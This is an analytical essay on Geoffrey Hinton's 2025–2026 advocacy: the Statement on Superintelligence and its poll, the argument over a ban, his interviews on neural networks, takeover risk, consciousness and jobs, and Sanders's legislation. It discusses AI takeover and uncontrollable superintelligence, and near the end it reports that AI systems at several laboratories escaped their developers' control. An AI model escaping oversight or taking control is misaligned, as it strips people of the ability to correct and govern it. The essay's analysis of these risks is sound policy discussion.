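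FLI's list of signatories included Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. In May 2023, Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". That statement did not commit them to any specific action, whereas the October statement called for a prohibition on something that several companies had announced they were trying to build.

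### The poll

FLI published a survey alongside the Statement as evidence that public buy-in was missing. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with answers weighted to match the population and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. They also rated possible benefits and risks.

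When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% chose one of the two most cautious answers. Of all respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% gave answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and 16% were content for development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

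Max Tegmark, FLI's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". That includes about 11% who would leave development to normal business, as well as ambiguous and undecided respondents. The 64% figure, still a large majority, is the better one to use.

The support found in the survey is probably less firm than it looks. Many respondents may never have thought about superhuman AI before reading the survey's paragraph about it, where they learned that many researchers expect it to follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents could also support several policies at once, and some supported contradictory ones. Among those who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. But respondents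 who knew more about AI were more concerned. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest.

Survey respondents also preferred that international scientific organisations judge safety, followed closely by national regulators, and put the companies developing AI fourth. They were not optimistic about getting their way, since 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI regardless.

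### Why Hinton signed

Hinton shared that expectation, which makes his signature puzzling. He also had not signed a milder FLI letter in March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 27,000 people signed that letter within weeks. Hinton told his audience at Ai4, which included a Las Vegas Review-Journal reporter, that the request had sounded "infeasible". He still worked for Google when the letter came out, which would have made signing awkward in any case.

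Later that spring he said that stopping AI might be rational but that expecting it to happen was naive, partly because companies and countries compete (MIT Sloan). He told WIRED that he had never said AI should be stopped, because it could do wonderful things (*What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*). He wanted equal effort put into preventing the bad consequences. By December 2024 he was asking for at least a third of computing resources to be used to keep AI aligned with human intentions (Jin and Qian).

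He was just as definite in 2025. In July Richard Dearlove, a former British intelligence chief and a host of the One Decision podcast, suggested a treaty like those on nuclear arms. Hinton replied that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, whereas AI has too many good uses for anyone to give it up. He added that nobody could check what other countries were developing without access to all their servers, which those countries would never grant. In August he said that people would have to find a way to live with superintelligent AI. On 9 October, thirteen days before FLI released the Statement, The Singju Post published the interview in which he told Stewart that "we're not going to stop the development".

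Hardin's release quotes about a dozen supporters but not Hinton, so his reasons have to be inferred from what he said elsewhere. He may see no conflict, because prohibiting superintelligence is not the same as stopping AI. His remark about good uses fits this reading, since better medical scans and cheaper tutoring don't require a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Several signatories made the same point. But his remark about servers counts against this reading, since inspectors would need the same access to enforce a ban on superintelligence. Arguably, they would only have to watch the few data centres large enough to train such a system, but Hinton's answer to Dearlove made no such exception. In both July and August, he also said that the task was to make superintelligence itself benevolent or to live with it.

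The ban is conditional and would end once scientists know how to develop superintelligence safely. This is a strict version of the wish Hinton expressed to Stewart, that since AI is going to be developed, "we should try and do it safely". He added that people might not manage it.

The word "controllably" is harder for him to accept. A perfect AI mother of the kind he proposed in Las Vegas would be safe, but nobody could correct or remove it. It would therefore fail the Statement's first condition if that condition is read literally, and if Hinton is right that no superintelligence can be controlled, the prohibition would be permanent. He may have taken "controllably" to describe the development process, or he may not have minded the wording of a sentence he broadly agreed with.

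Hinton may also have signed to put pressure on governments, without much hope that they would comply. He told Stewart that the world needs strong democratic governments that cooperate to keep AI "well regulated and not developed dangerously", and that it is moving quickly in the opposite direction.

His other signatures fit this explanation. The Shanghai Consensus had asked for red lines in July. On 22 September, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly, with Hinton among its more than 200 prominent signatories. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust means of enforcement. Its examples included AI that copies itself without human permission and AI that impersonates people. A government could adopt such rules without restricting most of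 the industry. Hinton was therefore already asking for narrow prohibitions while telling interviewers that a general one was hopeless.

Little suggests that Hinton changed his mind about what will happen. Three weeks after signing, he still called AI mothers the only way he could see to live with a superintelligence. He would have had little need for such a solution if he had expected the prohibition to work. His words best support the view that he thought the conditional demand he signed was right but did not expect governments to meet it.

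Hinton's willingness to sign did change. In 2025 he no longer treated infeasibility as a reason to stay off a list, as he had in 2023. A difference between the texts may explain this. The pause letter required laboratories to halt work at once, while the Statement has no date and would leave ordinary AI development alone. Others drew the same distinction. Mowshowitz had declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, two signatories who had held back from earlier appeals to pause AI likewise explain their decision.

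### The argument over a ban without a plan

Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Trump administration's AI strategy, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. In the exchange that followed, which Mowshowitz's post recounts, Ball thought that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was worldwide coordination, which would require a global organisation with practically unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

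Krishnan's label is unfair to the text and fits badly with his own view that even AGI is not coming soon. If he is right about AGI, a ban on superintelligence would interfere with very little for years. Russell went to the other extreme, saying the call was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. Licensing rules for drugs and aircraft work in roughly this way. But regulators know how to test a drug, and nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe, so for now the requirement would amount to a ban.

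The writer Scott Alexander gave a good answer to the charge of vagueness. He defended statements of intent that don't specify a method, because they let people find out how many others agree and then work out specific plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement.

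Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition that it be proven safe worried him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had thought the condition was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball's worry makes sense, because satisfying scientists that superintelligence is safe would probably require experiments on systems close to it, and whoever had permission to run them would hold a very valuable monopoly.

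That leaves Ball's claim that the choice is between a race and an overmighty world authority. One of his critics objected that governments already ban dangerous technologies without centralising power. They do, but most of those bans still work when some people cheat, whereas a single successful violation of a superintelligence ban might defeat its purpose. Enforcement would therefore have to be unusually thorough, which is close to the objection Hinton had raised in July. Mowshowitz replied that people can oppose building superintelligence at the first opportunity without endorsing a world authority, and that they are more likely to find a third option if they first establish how many of them are opposed. This justifies signing, but it doesn't show that a third option exists.

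### A request from inside the laboratories

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Such tools could supply part of what the Statement lacks, since a government cannot enforce a ban on development it has no way to slow. By early December Congress had not passed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

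## American podcasts and public interviews, July to December

Between July and December, Hinton also gave a run of interviews, mostly to American hosts and for people who knew little about AI:

- 24 July, the podcast One Decision: why AI would cost some workers their jobs and let others do more.
- 9 October, *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*: a long lesson on how neural networks learn, and a warning about American cuts to science.
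- 30 October, *The Good Fight* with the political scientist Yascha Mounk: a second lesson, and an attack on the older school of AI that worked by logical rules.
- 31 October, Bloomberg TV's *Wall Street Week*: the claim that AI investment can pay only by replacing workers, which Fortune reported the next day.
- 13 November, Vox Media's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Rings the Warning Bells*, an episode of *On with Kara Swisher*: AI policy, and whether the AI bubble was about to burst.
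- 18 November, Georgetown University, with Senator Bernie Sanders: unemployment, robot armies and faked videos.
- 5 December, GZERO World's *The Human Cost of AI* (2025), with Ian Bremmer: his main warnings and the maternal instincts proposal, for public television.
- 28 December, CNN's *State of the Union* (2025): forecasts for 2026, and the remark that he was "probably more worried" than in 2023.

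Hinton told One Decision that he was talking to the public because big technology companies push politicians in one direction and the public has to push them in the other, as it had to over climate change.

### The bird detector

Stewart told Hinton that AI looked to him like a slightly more flattering search engine. Hinton answered by explaining layer by layer how a neural network decides whether a picture contains a bird.

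The picture has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so the bottom layer has a million simulated neurons, each active in proportion to the brightness of one pixel. No single pixel is evidence of a bird, because the bird might be an ostrich close up or a seagull in the distance. Neurons in the next layer therefore detect small pieces of edge. One of them might have positive connections to a column of three pixels and negative connections to the three pixels just to the right. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every connection has a strength of 1 or −1. An evenly bright patch gives 3 − 3 = 0, and the neuron does not fire. If the left column is bright and the right one is dark, the total is 3 − 0 = 3, and the neuron fires.

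The network needs a huge number of these detectors to cover every position, angle and scale. In the layer above, one neuron responds to two rows of edges that meet in a point, which may be a beak, and another responds to a ring of edges, which may be an eye. Higher still, a neuron responds to a possible beak and a possible eye in the right relative position. An image with a head, a foot and the tip of a wing probably shows a bird.

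Nobody could set all these connections by hand. Hinton describes a slow alternative, which is to start with small random strengths, so that the network's answer to every picture is "50% bird", then strengthen one connection slightly and see whether the answers to a batch of pictures improve on average. This would work eventually, but it would take too long, because a large network has a trillion connections and each needs many adjustments. Networks instead use backpropagation, which sends the gap between the network's answer and the right one back through the layers. Calculus then shows, for every connection at once, whether to strengthen or weaken it. Each step is meant to improve the answer only slightly. Hinton told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that if the network's answer for a picture of a bird is 55%, the aim is to raise it to 55.001%.

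After about a month of this, the network contains edge, beak and eye detectors that nobody designed. Hinton said that he and his colleagues thought they had solved the problem in 1986, but were disappointed because they needed roughly a million times more computing power and data. He told Mounk that many people had invented backpropagation, and that his own group had shown that it could learn the meanings of words. He also praised Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised him in Las Vegas, for building the large collection of labelled pictures that computer vision needed. Language models don't need such labels, because the next word in any document is already the right answer.

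The lesson also supports his warnings. Developers write the learning rule, but the network learns the rest from data, and Hinton told Stewart that some of the detectors it forms are very hard to interpret. Developers therefore cannot remove a bad tendency by deleting a line of code. On One Decision, he compared this limited control to a parent's control over a child and complained that developers train chatbots on everything they can find, including the diaries of serial killers.

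His further claim, that predicting words forces a network to understand them, is less secure. He told Mounk that a table of common phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and", but that a system that predicts answers as well as possible must understand the questions. That may be true of a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect, so how much they understand has to be tested.

Stewart called this the clearest explanation he had ever heard. After the point where he thanks Hinton, the transcript on The Singju Post wrongly puts the words of the show's staff under Hinton's name, including a remark about the campaign to ban autonomous weapons.

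### Misuse and takeover

Stewart was more afraid of the people who own AI than of AI itself. Hinton replied that there are two kinds of risk, bad actors misusing AI and AI itself becoming the bad actor. He considered misuse more urgent. He gave election manipulation as an example and agreed when Stewart suggested new nerve agents as another. He thought an AI takeover was the risk that might destroy humanity, though a lethal, contagious and slow-acting virus would be comparably bad. He called AI's electricity use and a possible financial crash real but much smaller threats.

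The distinction is useful because a remedy for one danger may not reduce the other. A perfectly obedient AI would never take over, but it would help a terrorist as readily as a doctor. Hinton also told Stewart that reinforcement learning from human feedback shapes a model only superficially, and that somebody else can shape it differently. A country that published a benevolent model might therefore help others make a malicious one. On One Decision, he said he hoped those with the most resources would build powerful benevolent AIs to control malicious ones, so he does not treat the two problems as entirely separate.

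Some of Hinton's evidence about elections is weak. He told Stewart that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data for targeted advertising in the Brexit referendum, and that nobody had properly investigated whether this decided the result. Britain's Information Commissioner did investigate the company, and concluded in 2020 that it had not worked on the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. He also hinted to Stewart that somebody was collecting data on American citizens to corrupt the midterm elections. In July he had openly accused the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, of doing this, but had added that it was "just speculation on my part", a caveat he did not repeat to Stewart.

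### The prism and the pink elephants

When Stewart suggested that a sentient AI might turn on people, Hinton asked why he connected the two, and said that most people do not know what they mean by "sentient". Hinton thinks they picture the mind as an inner theatre. If he took LSD and reported a subjective experience of little pink elephants, they would suppose that his theatre contained elephants of some kind that only he could see. In his view, he would only be telling them that his perceptual system was misleading him, and that there would have to be pink elephants in front of him for it to be working properly.

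He then applies this to a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts an object straight in front of the chatbot and asks it to point to the object, which it does correctly. Then the person secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to one side. After learning about the prism, the chatbot says that the object is really straight ahead but that it "had the subjective experience" that the object was off to one side. Hinton says that the chatbot would be using the words exactly as people do, and so would have had a subjective experience. He gave the same example on One Decision, and in his Shanghai dialogue with Zhou Bowen he also claimed that chatbots have subjective experiences.

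The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known reason to resist this kind of argument. He distinguishes explaining what a mind does, such as telling objects apart and reporting on its own states, from explaining why any of this feels like something, which in 1995 he called the "hard problem" of consciousness. The prism example deals only with what the chatbot does. A programmer could write a few lines of code that compare an object's apparent position with its corrected one and print Hinton's sentence, and hardly anyone would think the code had an experience.

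Hinton would reply that "what it feels like" again assumes an inner theatre. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers have defended views close to his, so he is taking a side in a long dispute. It was therefore unfair to compare his opponents, as he did when he spoke to Stewart, to people who think the earth is 6,000 years old.

His account also seems incomplete, because someone with a toothache and a rotten tooth has a subjective experience although nothing is wrong with their perception. Hinton told One Decision that a robot could be embarrassed without going red, in the sense that the situation would be unpleasant and the robot would avoid it in future. It is easy to build a robot that avoids situations, but the dispute is over whether anything would be unpleasant for it.

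Chatbots' statements about themselves also cannot settle whether they have experiences. Hinton thinks they deny it only because they learned from people with false beliefs about machines, but a chatbot that claimed to have an experience would have learned to say so from the same people.

### Science funding

Hinton told Stewart that the United States was ahead of China in AI, though by less than it thought, and that it would lose its lead. He said that anyone who wanted a country to be behind in 20 years should attack its research universities and cut its grants for basic science, and he called interfering with such funding "eating the seed corn". He said deep learning came out of decades of steady public funding, which he guessed had cost less in total than one B-1 bomber.

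The history of Hinton's field supports his view on the value of patient funding, but less clearly his view on who benefits. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition happened in Toronto, and Google soon bought the resulting start-up, as Combs recalls in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*. An American company thus gained a lead from Canadian research. Google's own researchers then developed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The better argument for Hinton's view is probably that a country that stops funding science also loses the people science trains.

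In the same interview, Hinton said that most experts expect AI to be much smarter than people within 20 years. If they are right, the contest with China may be over before the cuts have their full effect.

### Jobs

On One Decision, Hinton illustrated his argument about jobs with a story about his niece, who answers letters for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but with a chatbot drafting it, she needed five. Her employer could then handle the same number of letters with a fifth of the staff, or five times as many with the same staff. If the number of letters only doubled, it would need two-fifths of the staff. Hinton thinks people would happily take five times as much medical care, so efficiency does no harm to jobs in that field, but he thinks demand in many other fields soon reaches a limit.

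Hinton went further at Georgetown. People who lost jobs to earlier inventions found others, but as Combs quotes him, he said that this time they would have none to move to if AI matched or exceeded human intelligence. The Hoya, a Georgetown student newspaper, printed the claim without the condition, which makes it sound like a forecast about the next few years. The claim is much more plausible with the condition, because AI could then do any new job too. Even so, people might keep work that others want a human to do, or that there isn't enough computing power for AI to do, though possibly at very low wages.

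Asked on *Wall Street Week* whether the money now going into AI could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton answered, "I believe that it can't". Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, notes that OpenAI alone had announced infrastructure deals worth $1 trillion. Subscriptions would struggle to cover that sum, since 830 million people would have to pay $20 a month for five years to raise it, even without counting running costs. But businesses may pay for AI that lets their existing staff produce more, as the health service might. Investors' bet on replacing workers may also fail.

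Hinton pointed out at Georgetown that if workers do not get paid, nobody will buy the companies' products. This does not give any one company a reason to avoid cutting wages, because it saves the full amount it cuts, while its own sales fall by only a small part of that amount.

Economists disagree about how much of this has begun. Some point out that earlier technologies created jobs as well as destroying them. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, mentions studies in which AI made existing workers more productive without mass layoffs, but also an analysis that found job openings had fallen by roughly 30% since ChatGPT appeared. That fall is weak evidence by itself, because American interest rates rose steeply at about the same time. A Stanford study that Sanders cited in the Senate is stronger evidence, because it compared occupations.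 It found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service.

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is a reason to treat his predictions about jobs with caution. He said then that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His niece's letters suggest another explanation, since medicine is the field in which he expects demand to grow with efficiency. Radiologists also do much besides reading scans.

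Call centres suit Hinton's argument better. He used them as an example at Georgetown and told CNN that AI could already replace call-centre jobs. Customer service is also one of the exposed occupations in the Stanford study, but a relative decline among younger workers does not show that AI can replace call-centre staff altogether.

On CNN Hinton said that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and that it could already do coding projects of about an hour. Ma's article misreports this as AI doing in minutes what used to take an hour. At Hinton's rate, it would be a little over four years before AI could do a project that takes a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Progress has since been faster, and by December 2026 AI often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which at his rate would not have happened until well into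 2027. Hinton expected very few software engineering jobs to survive once AI could do projects lasting months, but, as with the letters, that depends on how much more software people want.

Hinton thinks the remedy is political, because higher productivity should benefit everyone and the problem lies in "how we organize society". He told One Decision that a universal basic income would stop people starving but would not give them dignity. Richard Dearlove objected that a state that hands out everyone's income would tend towards autocracy. Hinton said he had not heard that argument before and found it interesting.

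### How audiences and the press reacted

Hinton's hosts were mostly sympathetic. Dearlove came closest to challenging him when he brought up a report by the evaluation group METR that, as he understood it, showed AI was massively overhyped. Hinton conceded that people sometimes see more intelligence in these systems than they have, but said critics had called neural networks overhyped for many years and had been wrong.

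Students at Georgetown seem to have taken the message personally. One told The Hoya that the talk "honestly scared" her because it suddenly felt very real. Another admired Hinton's comparison of AI agents with politicians, who start out wanting to do good and soon find they need more control. In The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), a student about to graduate connected AI with the daily articles about her poor job prospects, and another was most interested in who governs AI and who profits from it, which was Sanders's theme more than Hinton's. At the end, Sanders asked who was worried about AI, and almost every hand went up, according to Georgetown's Institute of Politics and Public Service. Many students had also raised their hands to say AI was a positive force in their lives.

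Press coverage did not divide neatly by party. Futurism's *Model Citizen*, a sardonic piece on the CNN interview, joked that AI would soon "liberate us from all our horrible low-paying jobs". Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI, says 'science-fiction fear' of it running the world* repeated the senator's appeal to Hinton's authority without a rebuttal. The conservative objection, from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, was to Sanders's economics. Rinehart's *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025) responded to a report that had appeared six weeks before the Georgetown event.

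### Sanders's use of Hinton

That report shows that Sanders had reached his views on jobs without the Georgetown event, which matters for judging Hinton's influence. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT which tasks in the government's job descriptions a machine could do. They admitted that this had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", but Sanders left out that caveat when he repeated the number. Their executive summary does not mention Hinton. The two men had probably spoken by then, since Hinton told Stewart three days later that he had recently talked to Sanders, who was "getting the idea".

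Hinton's influence is easier to document on loss of control. Soon after Georgetown, Sanders wrote in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that Hinton had recently told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. Sanders asked whether people might then lose control of the planet. On CNN in December, he cited the Georgetown discussion as a reason to take that fear seriously. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that many experts, including Hinton, had told him there was "a real chance" of losing control. He cited Hinton again later that year, along with Bengio, in a statement on X reported in Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026).

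By Sanders's account, Hinton was one of the people who persuaded him that the danger was real, or at least gave him the authority to say so. But in the February speech Sanders promised a bill to ban new data centres, citing jobs, children's mental health and electricity prices as well as loss of control. Hinton had asked for something much milder on CNN, where he said the least governments could do was make companies test their chatbots properly before release.

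On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not name Hinton. It justifies the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their developers' control. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, also presented the bill as a response to those incidents. Hinton's warnings came before the bill, but the timing is not evidence that they led to it.

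Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also differs from the Statement on Superintelligence that Hinton signed in October 2025. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI. It would also make the ban permanent, whereas the statement left open the possibility of lifting it.
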